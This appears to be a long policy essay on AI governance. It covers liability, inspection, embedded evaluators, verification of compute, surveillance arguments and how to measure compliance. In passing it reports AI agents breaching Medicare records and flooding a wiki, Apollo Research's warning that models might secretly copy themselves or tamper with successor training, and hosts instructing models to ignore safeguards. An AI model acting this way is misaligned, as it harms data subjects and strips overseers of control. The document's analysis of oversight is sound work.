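OpenAI told the agency it had no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or deleted anything. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company later apologised for the breach and for its response. The direct harm was small, but it also gave the victim nothing to notice, because copying data leaves the original in place.

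A duty to report may not be enough. The government eventually found out without an inspector at OpenAI, but it learned only what OpenAI had found in its own logs and chosen to disclose. Three months after its agents flooded the German wiki with edits, OpenAI had still not announced the incident. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

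The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the Prime Minister's department (PM&C), judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure in the Medicare case inadequate. It recommended that the government consider requiring AI companies to report incidents by a deadline. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

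Penalties for hiding a breach would have to be very large if nobody could check the logs. Suppose admitting a breach costs a company 20 million dollars in lawsuits and lost customers. If there is a 2% chance that anyone else would discover it, the penalty must exceed 1 billion dollars. If an outsider with access to the logs would find half of all such breaches, a penalty of just over 40 million dollars is enough.

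### When nobody can be traced, punished or made to pay

In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American news offices and senators, and five people died. The FBI took almost seven years to settle on a suspect, a scientist at an army laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors charged him. An expert panel later concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

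Segerson's charge on the farms around a lake works without tracing the pollution to any one of them. But the state cannot list everyone who might be able to make a pathogen, as it can list the farms, and few people would accept a fine for murders committed by a stranger.

Punishment also fails to deter people who are willing to accept it. In 1995 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Japan had the death penalty then, and in 2018 it hanged 13 of the cult's members. Such a group would also ignore a requirement to buy insurance.

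The condition that society can make good the damage does not rule out letting people drive without an inspector in every car, even though no payment brings back a person who dies in a crash. A single crash kills few people, and the authorities can learn from it and change the road, the car or the rule before many more die. Paying for damage afterwards works badly when the first accident could be so large that there is little chance to correct the rule.

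A scarce input can make up for all these failures. If a terrorist could build a nuclear bomb at home, it would fail all four conditions. But a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and no terrorist group is believed to have ever had a nuclear bomb. Input controls work less well against states, because a determined state may learn to make the input itself.

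### Why liability and a minimum standard work together

Liability can help even when somebody has to observe conduct. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) showed that combining liability with regulation is often better than using either alone.

In his model, a firm spends an amount *x* on care, which lowers its chance of an accident, *p*(*x*). Firms differ in the harm *h* that an accident would do. Each firm knows its own *h*, while the regulator knows only how *h* varies across firms. Society is best off if each firm minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. A firm that faces only liability minimises

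*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is what the firm owns. Like the owner of the chemical tank, the firm spends too little on care if *q* is below 1 or *h* exceeds *y*. But more dangerous firms still spend more than safer ones, until the harm they could do exceeds what they own.

A regulator who relies only on a standard has to set the same one for every firm. The best single standard is the level of care that suits a firm of average danger, so safe firms spend too much on care and dangerous firms too little. If firms are also liable for harm, the regulator can lower the standard. Safe firms then spend less, and the threat of lawsuits still makes dangerous firms do more than the standard requires.

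In Shavell's numerical example, a firm that spends *x* dollars on care has an accident with probability *e*<sup>−*x*/10</sup>, and the harm is equally likely to be any amount from 10,000 to 100,000 dollars. Ideally, firms whose accidents would do the least harm would spend about 69 dollars on care, and those whose accidents would do the most would spend about 92. A regulator using only a standard would require every firm to spend 86.12 dollars.

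| Firm's assets and chance of a lawsuit | Best standard when firms are also liable | Firms that do more than the standard requires | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 dollars, 90% | 70 dollars | Those that could do more than about 13,000 dollars of harm | Both |
| 70,000 dollars, 65% | 76 dollars | Those that could do more than about 31,000 | Both |
| 60,000 dollars, 50% | 86.12 dollars | None | The standard alone |

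Liability alone is best only if victims always sue and firms can always pay in full. If firms are poor enough and lawsuits rare enough, as in the last row, liability adds nothing and safety depends entirely on the standard.

Shavell also considers the case where the regulator understands a danger better than the firms do. If the firms in the first row expect it to cause 10,000 dollars of extra harm and the regulator knows the true figure is 20,000, the best standard rises from 70 dollars to 81. If the regulator knows there is no extra harm, the best standard is zero, because the firms are already too cautious.

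Firms in the model cannot operate unless they meet the standard, so somebody must be able to check whether they do. AI developers resemble the firms in the last row if a catastrophe would cost far more than they own, or if outsiders seldom learn what the developers' agents have done. In either case, developers need a standard that somebody can check, and liability is useful mainly for smaller harms that victims notice.

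### Three kinds of conduct that fail the test

| Conduct | Why paying afterwards fails | Scarce input | Whom to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the strongest models and using them inside a company | Harm may stay hidden, or cost more than the company owns | Chips, but ordinary research needs them too | A few developers |
| A secret training run by a state | No court can make the state pay without its consent | Chips, unless the state makes its own | Large data centres |
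| Helping someone make a weapon that could kill thousands | The killer may not fear punishment, and the harm is irreparable | DNA and some materials, for now | Sellers, laboratories and companies that host models |

Testing a company's model just before release misses what it does earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also warns that a model might run unauthorized copies of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. The damage might appear months later in a different model. Limiting the company's chips would slow its lawful work as much as its dangerous work.

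A state that trains a powerful model in secret faces no insurer and can usually ignore foreign courts. Other countries could notice a data centre built for the purpose, but a state with a million H100 chips in ordinary data centres could do a three-month run of 10²⁶ operations on about 3% of them. Counting chips would not reveal that run, so inspectors would also have to learn what the chips were computing.

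A company that hosts a model can watch for requests about weapons. When people run open-weight models at home, only DNA sellers and other suppliers can check for signs of weapons-making, and they would miss a skilled person who doesn't need a supplier.

### What two weapons treaties show about inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's role only in 1992.

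The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. Inspectors compare the operators' accounts with their own measurements, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to notice within about a month if that much separated plutonium goes missing.

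This system can also fail. Iraq worked on a bomb in the 1980s, partly at sites next to those the inspectors visited, and the agency discovered the extent of the work only after the 1991 Gulf War. Many states have since accepted wider inspections, which include sampling soil and dust for traces of undeclared work. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspection did not prevent the test, but the expulsion gave other countries nearly four years' warning.

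The treaties differ partly because growing dangerous bacteria is easier to hide than enriching uranium. Enrichment usually takes a large plant, and instruments can measure the product. Someone can grow the bacteria from one vial, in equipment that also makes vaccines, and sterilise everything before an inspector arrives. Politics mattered too. Negotiators spent six years on an inspection system for the biological treaty, and in 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets.

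Training a very large model, like enriching uranium, takes a large plant and a great deal of power. States could therefore agree to inspect a few large data centres and have a fair chance of noticing an undeclared one, though they would still miss small ones. The finished model is more like the vial, because people can copy it easily and hide it anywhere. Inspectors would learn little about who uses a model after someone copies it out of the building.

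### Evaluators inside companies

An inspector cannot learn how a company's models behave by counting its chips. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. An evaluator can read the confidential material and tell the public its conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

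The public still sees much less than the evaluator. In November METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but cannot judge how METR interpreted it, and METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations.

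OpenAI has agreed to narrower arrangements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists rules on the scope of the work, conflicts of interest and publication. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.

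Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the scheme but notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators the same access as an employee. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports a concern that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. An evaluator who may read a random fifth of the logs has a 20% chance of finding a breach that appears in only one log. The chance could be lower if the company chooses which logs to show. Apollo can at least explain publicly what limited its work.

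Outside testers have also found gaps in companies' own monitoring, so evaluators cannot rely on a company's alarms to decide where to look. Nuclear inspectors visit under a treaty, but these evaluators need an invitation, and an AI company can decline to invite anyone or let an agreement lapse. Evaluators do not see developers that never invite them, and an evaluator who works on a project for six weeks does not see what happens afterward.

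A legislature could make such access a condition of building the strongest models. It would then have to decide who pays the evaluators, what they must report to the state, and what companies may redact. Letting a company hide trade secrets from the public is reasonable, but there is less reason to let it hide them from a regulator bound to secrecy.

### Proving something about a computation without revealing it

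Cryptography may allow a company or a state to prove a fact about a calculation while keeping the calculation secret. Such a zero-knowledge proof could work like this:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a short code computed from its program and data. It cannot change either one later without the code ceasing to match.
2. After training, it produces a proof of an agreed statement, such as that the run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.
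3. Anyone can check the proof against the published code, but the proof does not reveal the data or the model.

The method relies on random questions that a cheat could answer only by luck. If the chance of passing each question is one in two, the chance of passing twenty is about one in a million. But producing a proof has usually taken far more computing than the calculation itself, which is a serious drawback for a training run that already takes months.

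A less demanding method is to repeat part of the work. Suppose a developer saves its progress at 10,000 points and falsifies 1% of the steps between them. An inspector who re-runs 300 randomly chosen steps has about a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified step, using 3% of the original computing. The inspector could do this on a sealed computer at the developer's own site, so that the data never leaves.

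Both methods check only the calculations that the developer declares. A proof that one run stayed below the limit does not rule out another run on hidden chips, so inspectors would still need to count the chips and account for the time on each. Chip location checks could help with the count. Even if the proof is truthful, a model trained with less computing than the limit allows may still be dangerous.

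### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

None of these methods would detect one person working at home with the skill, the model and the materials to kill thousands. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what it would take to stop such people. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are beneficial, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His argument has six steps.

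1. **A black ball may exist.** Bombs happen to need rare materials. Bostrom imagines that people could instead have made one by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass.
2. **Some people would use it whatever the punishment.** He thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million. In a world of eight billion people, that would be more than 8,000.
3. **Milder measures would fail.** Secrets leak or other people rediscover them, and nobody can remove all the glass and metal from the world. Halving the number of people who want destruction might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because very few may be enough.
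4. **States would therefore have to watch people closely enough to stop an attack in preparation.** Bostrom describes a "freedom tag" worn around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software would examine the recordings and pass anything suspicious to an officer.
5. **Every state would have to do it.** A single country that refused would give attackers somewhere to work, so the world would need an authority able to overrule it.
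6. **States might have to build the system in advance.** Once the danger was clear, there might be too little time to negotiate a treaty and set up the surveillance.

Bostrom thinks it unreasonable to be confident that no black ball exists, but he does not claim that one does. He offers the argument as one consideration in favour of the system, and says that an overall judgment on whether states should build it would have to weigh others.

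Some critics question the early steps of the argument. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want a global catastrophe and that technological development need not continue. The first point is weak if one person is enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is stronger, because governments can refuse to fund particular research without halting science. Bostrom agrees that governments should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but expects this to delay the danger more often than remove it. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier and warns against relying too much on governance.

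Errors would also be a serious problem. If the software wrongly raised an alarm about one person in 100,000 each day, a population of eight billion would produce 80,000 false alarms a day, or about 29 million a year. Even if all 8,000 would-be attackers struck in the same year, there would be more than 3,600 false alarms for each of them. Officers could dismiss most of these with a quick look, but tired officers might also dismiss a real alarm. If the system caught 99% of the attackers, it would miss 80, which is too many if each could destroy a city.

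Bostrom estimates that the tags would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, less than 1% of the world's income, so money may not be the main obstacle. Getting rival states to let one authority inspect them all looks harder, since they have not agreed on inspections for germ weapons.

The most serious objection is that surveillance could be abused. Bostrom himself notes that it could protect a despot from rebellion and help an intolerant majority crush unpopular beliefs, and that a captured world government might never fall. Suppose universal surveillance removed a 2% risk of devastation but created a 5% risk of permanent tyranny. It would be worth having only if the devastation were more than two and a half times as bad as the tyranny. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and surveillance could also create new enemies.

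Bostrom's argument works if the technology is easy to use, its materials are widely available and no defence exists. None of these is yet clearly true of engineered pathogens, the most likely candidate. For biology, he suggests narrower measures that a state can adopt without watching anyone's home, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely watched companies make DNA for everyone instead of selling the machines that make it.

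### Making targets harder to harm

Society can also reduce the damage from unseen acts. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protections besides making models behave well and keeping them from people who would misuse them. They want a broad range of defences and call resilience the most neglected of these.

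Defenders can harden a target without any information about the attacker. After the Medicare breach, PM&C recommended replacing old government systems, connecting fewer of them to the internet and using AI to defend them. These measures would work equally well against a criminal, a foreign spy or another company's stray AI agent.

Someone may still have to check that the target protects itself. Suppose better security costs a hospital $10,000 a year and cuts its yearly chance of a million-dollar break-in from 2% to 0.5%, preventing $15,000 of expected harm a year. If the hospital bears only $600,000 of the loss and its patients bear the rest, the security saves it only $9,000 a year, so the hospital will not buy it. A state can require the hospital to buy the security, and checking that it has done so is far easier than finding the attackers, because the hospital has a known address and gains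 nothing from a break-in.

Targets can also become more fragile while governments try to protect them. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks. A power company that can still run its network by hand when the AI fails is safer whether an attack or a mistake caused the failure.

Hardening against a pathogen means cleaner indoor air, stocks of good masks and early detection of outbreaks. Unlike a vaccine, clean air and masks can work against an airborne disease that nobody has yet identified. They would reduce deaths, perhaps greatly, but would not prevent all of them. Hardening would do much less against a nuclear bomb, so states still send inspectors to count plutonium.

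## Telling whether a rule works when compliance is invisible

Suppose a state bans a hidden practice, and its inspectors record 40 breaches in the first year. If they catch 80% of breaches, there were 50, but if they catch 2%, there were 2,000. The recorded number is the true number multiplied by the chance of detection, and an evaluator usually knows neither. A year with no recorded breaches may mean that everyone obeyed or that inspectors couldn't detect the breaches.

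A rise in reports is just as hard to interpret. In 2024 the United States widened what online platforms must report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the national tip line for child sexual exploitation. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the increase to the new duty, so trafficking itself could have risen or fallen over those two years.

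An evaluator therefore needs a measure that the rule itself does not distort, or several measures with different blind spots.

### Audits, prices and sewage

A random audit avoids the bias of looking only where someone already suspects a breach, which is why the Danish tax study could measure evasion so well. If auditors check 300 random workshops and find no solvent in the drains, the state can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of workshops pour it away, by the same arithmetic as for the inspector who re-runs 300 steps of a training run. If the auditors would notice only half of the guilty workshops, the state can be equally confident only that fewer than 2% do.

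The state also needs a list to draw the sample from and a right to enter. It has neither for people who run AI models at home, but it could audit companies that host models for others.

Prices and purity can show whether an input control has any effect. After the 1995 shutdown of two methamphetamine suppliers, the drug's price rose, whereas falling demand would normally have lowered it. The same reasoning applies to smuggled AI chips. Suppose a restricted chip costs 30,000 dollars legally and 45,000 on the black market in China. The control adds about 15,000 dollars to the cost of each chip. If that gap closes, either smuggling has become easy or buyers have found a substitute. Open-weight models are free to copy, so they have no price to track.

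Chemists can estimate how much cocaine a town uses from its sewage, because the body turns part of each dose into another substance and excretes it. Suppose they find 500 nanograms of that substance per litre, and the town produces 200 litres of sewage per person each day. Every 1,000 residents then excrete 100 milligrams a day, which corresponds to roughly 350 milligrams of cocaine. The method does not require users to admit anything or identify them to the police. However, it does not show whether many people took a little or a few took a lot. For drugs such as ecstasy, which chemists measure in unchanged form, a dealer flushing his stock during a raid can produce the same reading as a weekend of heavy use.

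A model on a home computer leaves no such residue. It uses electricity, but so does a video game on the same graphics card.

### Asking victims

Victim surveys pick up unreported harm. If 3.5% of people in a random sample lost money to fraud last year and police records show only 0.5% of the population as fraud victims, about one victim in seven went to the police. Police figures could then double just because more victims came forward.

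Victims sometimes know things that experts cannot see, as when a girl knows that a nude photograph of her is fake because she never posed for it. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, children made 420 reports of suspected fake images in the first half of 2026 to Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get such images taken down. They made 397 in all of 2025. These figures include only children who came forward, and some of the fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software.

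Victims cannot report harm they never notice, such as a stolen copy of their medical records. Scam victims also rarely know whether a model wrote the messages, let alone whose computer it ran on.

### A question that protects the person answering

An evaluator can also ask people whether they have broken the rule, but those who have are likely to have good reason to lie. Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) proposed using chance to hide each person's true answer, even from the interviewer. His respondents would use a spinner, but later researchers developed a simpler version with a coin.

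Each person tosses a coin where the interviewer cannot see it. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they say yes whatever the truth is. About 50% of people therefore say yes because of the coin. If 58% say yes in total, the other 8 points come from the half who tossed heads:

true share = (0.58 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 16%

A yes is weak evidence against the person who gives it. Out of 100 people, 58 say yes and 16 of those have broken the rule, so a person who says yes has a 28% chance of being guilty.

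This privacy makes the estimate less precise. In a survey of 1,000 people, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the true share could be anything from 10% to 22%. If everyone answered a direct question honestly, the margin would be about 2 points.

*Estimating the prevalence of food risk increasing behaviours in UK kitchens* used two dice instead. Respondents said yes if the dice added up to 2, 3 or 4, said no on 11 or 12, and told the truth otherwise. Three quarters of them therefore answered truthfully, which makes the result more precise but protects them less.

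| Method, if the true share is 16% | People needed for the same precision | Chance that someone who says yes has done it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, with everyone honest | 1,000 | 100% |
| Two dice | About 2,700 | 51% |
| Coin | About 7,250 | 28% |

The coin method is nearly useless for rare conduct. Even if nobody had broken the rule, a survey of 1,000 people would have a margin of error of 6 percentage points, so it could not reliably distinguish a rate of 1% from zero. A company could use the method to estimate how many employees run forbidden models at work, but a government could not use it to estimate how many people want to make a pathogen.

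People also have to follow the instructions. If one in ten of those who toss tails say no instead of the required yes, because they don't want to look guilty, the share saying yes falls from 58% to 53% and the estimate falls from 16% to 6%.

*More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann 2018) tested such methods on about 6,000 people online. In one game, participants privately predicted a die roll and won two dollars if they said they had been right. Honest players win one time in six, so researchers can estimate how many people cheated from the claimed wins above that rate, but not who cheated. If 30% claimed to have won, for example, about 16% of those who lost must have lied.

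Höglinger and Jann then asked participants whether they had been honest. The method in which chance forces some of the answers did no better than asking directly. Another variant got more cheats to admit cheating, but it also wrongly counted more of the honest people as cheats. An older review of face-to-face and paper surveys found that these methods beat direct questions on average, though results varied widely. The coin toss is therefore worth using alongside other measures, but an evaluator should not treat its estimate as the truth.

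### AI-made abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and has them removed, publishes some of the most closely watched figures on AI misuse. IWF analysts identified 6,310 illegal AI-made still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). That count excludes videos, which rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* puts AI-made stills at about 1% of all the abuse images it recorded in 2025.

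The IWF counts images that the public reports or its own analysts find. It misses images that people keep private. The IWF acknowledges that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look, so the totals could rise just because it searched harder.

The counts could also fall because AI-made images became harder to recognise. Euronews (2026) reports that the analysts label an image as AI-made if it contains obvious mistakes, if the victim says so, or if its creator left information about how he made it. If analysts saw 10,000 AI-made images one year and recognised 60% of them, then saw 15,000 the next year and recognised 35%, the official count would fall from 6,000 to 5,250 while the real number rose by half. The IWF could guard against both problems by searching a fixed set of sites for the same number of hours each year, and by regularly testing its analysts on images whose origin it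 knows.

The totals do not show how many of the images came from open-weight models. The IWF says its analysts have seen offenders quickly take up the open-source video models released in 2025, but it does not count such cases.

A single tick-box made the American figures badly misleading. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before, and 1.1 million of them came from Amazon. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that the 380,000 reports Amazon sent in the first half of the year came from scanning its AI training data for known abuse images. None concerned an AI-made image, and some were false alarms. But Amazon had ticked the box marked "Generative AI", and for six months journalists and a Senate press release described a surge in AI-made images.

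Companies also failed to tick the box when they should have. NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 AI-made images and videos in reports from 2023 to 2025, while companies had flagged only about 11,000, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

Leaving out Amazon's reports does not solve the problem. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) compares the remaining total with 4,700 in 2023. But only about 7,000 of the 2025 reports concerned users who had made or possessed AI-made abuse images, and another 133,000 did not show how AI was involved.

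### Attacks and downloads

After a break-in, investigators can look for signs that a model was involved, such as a program that sends requests to a model on the same machine, or a file containing instructions to a model. They find little if the attacker ran the model on his own computer and sent only its output, because a fraudulent email looks the same wherever the model ran. Tse and colleagues add that users can strip out any watermark a developer builds into open weights.

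Forensic cases can give a false picture of which models criminals prefer. Developers of closed models can find misuse in their own logs and publish it, while developers of open-weight models have no such logs. If 30 published cases involve closed models and 3 involve open ones, the difference may reflect only which developers have logs.

Evidence that a local model was used can also mislead. In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced that it had found ransomware that used one of OpenAI's open-weight models to write its attack scripts. The ransomware turned out to be a research prototype from New York University.

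Download counts measure how often a file is downloaded, not how many people use it. An automated test that downloads a model 50 times a day adds 1,500 downloads a month, while a person who downloads it once and passes it to 100 friends adds one. If a site deletes a model, the download count stops, but people go on using their copies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, people have retrained many open-weight models for harmful tasks. An evaluator can count these models to see how many are available, and a sudden rise in their downloads is worth investigating, but neither figure shows what people did with them.

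### Open-weight models in the wild

Casper and colleagues say that getting better information on how people use open-weight models is one of the field's unsolved problems. One of the largest attempts is *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys. Over 293 days, the researchers searched the internet for publicly reachable computers running Ollama, a free program for using models locally, and found 175,108 in 130 countries. Nearly half of these hosts offered tools that let a model run programs as well as write text.

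At least 201 of these computers gave their models a standard set of instructions to ignore safeguards. The researchers could read the instructions in only about a quarter of cases, and judged that 7.5% of the instructions they could read could enable harm, according to Aaj TV's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*. The 201 would be about 0.5% of that quarter, so the estimated share of risky set-ups varies about sixteenfold with the definition.

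The study measured how people had set up their machines, not how they used them. Ollama accepts requests only from its own computer unless the owner changes a setting, so the scan missed everyone who left the setting alone, including any careful criminal. Strangers can use an exposed machine for free, so its owner may be a victim of the misuse.

Comparing scans is also risky. Cisco found about 1,100 exposed Ollama servers in 2025, according to TechInformed, while an earlier scan in Censys' *Ollama Drama* found 10,600. SentinelLABS's count was about 160 times Cisco's, but that doesn't show 160-fold growth, because SentinelLABS included every machine that appeared at any time in 293 days. Of those machines, 36% appeared only once, and about 23,000 formed a lasting core.

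Incident databases collect events that somebody noticed, usually because a journalist wrote about them. They miss secret harm, and their totals rise when the press becomes more interested in AI. Their entries can also record a possible harm as one that has happened. In the Ollama study, SentinelLABS counted exposed machines and described what criminals could do with them. The OECD's entry on the study, *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), which an AI system wrote, states that hackers are exploiting thousands of models for fraud and child abuse images, and classes this as harm that has already happened. It is therefore worth reading a sample of the entries before using incident counts to judge a rule.

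### Signs that a rule is failing unseen

Activity may move abroad or to a substitute. Suppose a country bans sites from hosting image models that imitate real people, and domestic downloads fall by 300,000 a month. If downloads from foreign sites rise by 260,000, the ban prevented at most 40,000. Evaluators should choose which foreign sites and substitutes to track before the rule takes effect, so that nobody can later select only those that make the rule look effective. They will still miss people who move to private chat groups, so a sudden drop in activity on public sites could mean that people stopped or that they moved out of view.

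A rule may drive out careful firms while careless ones stay, and official figures may not show it. The Texas bond rule had the opposite effect on oil producers. Suppose a country has 100 companies that host AI models. Fifty careful ones have one incident each a year and report it, while fifty careless ones have five each and report a tenth of them. The state learns of 75 of the 300 incidents. A costly new rule then drives out 30 careful companies, and their customers spread evenly among the rest. If incidents grow in proportion to customers, they rise to about 386 a year, but reports fall to about 64, so the rule appears to be working.

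Insurers and hosts may also treat their checks as a formality. An evaluator should be suspicious if an insurer charges every customer about the same, if a host approves almost every applicant, or if the number of reports grows but the reports don't become more useful. Amazon's AI division sent NCMEC an average of 84 reports a day in 2024 and more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025, but the reports gave investigators nothing to act on.

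The best way to check whether a company complies only on paper is to send it decoys, like the disguised orders that MIT researchers sent to DNA sellers. An evaluator could send a host 200 requests of the kind the host claims to refuse and count how many get through. The evaluator may need legal permission, especially where a successful request would produce an illegal image. The requests also have to change with each test, or a host could pass by blocking only the old ones.
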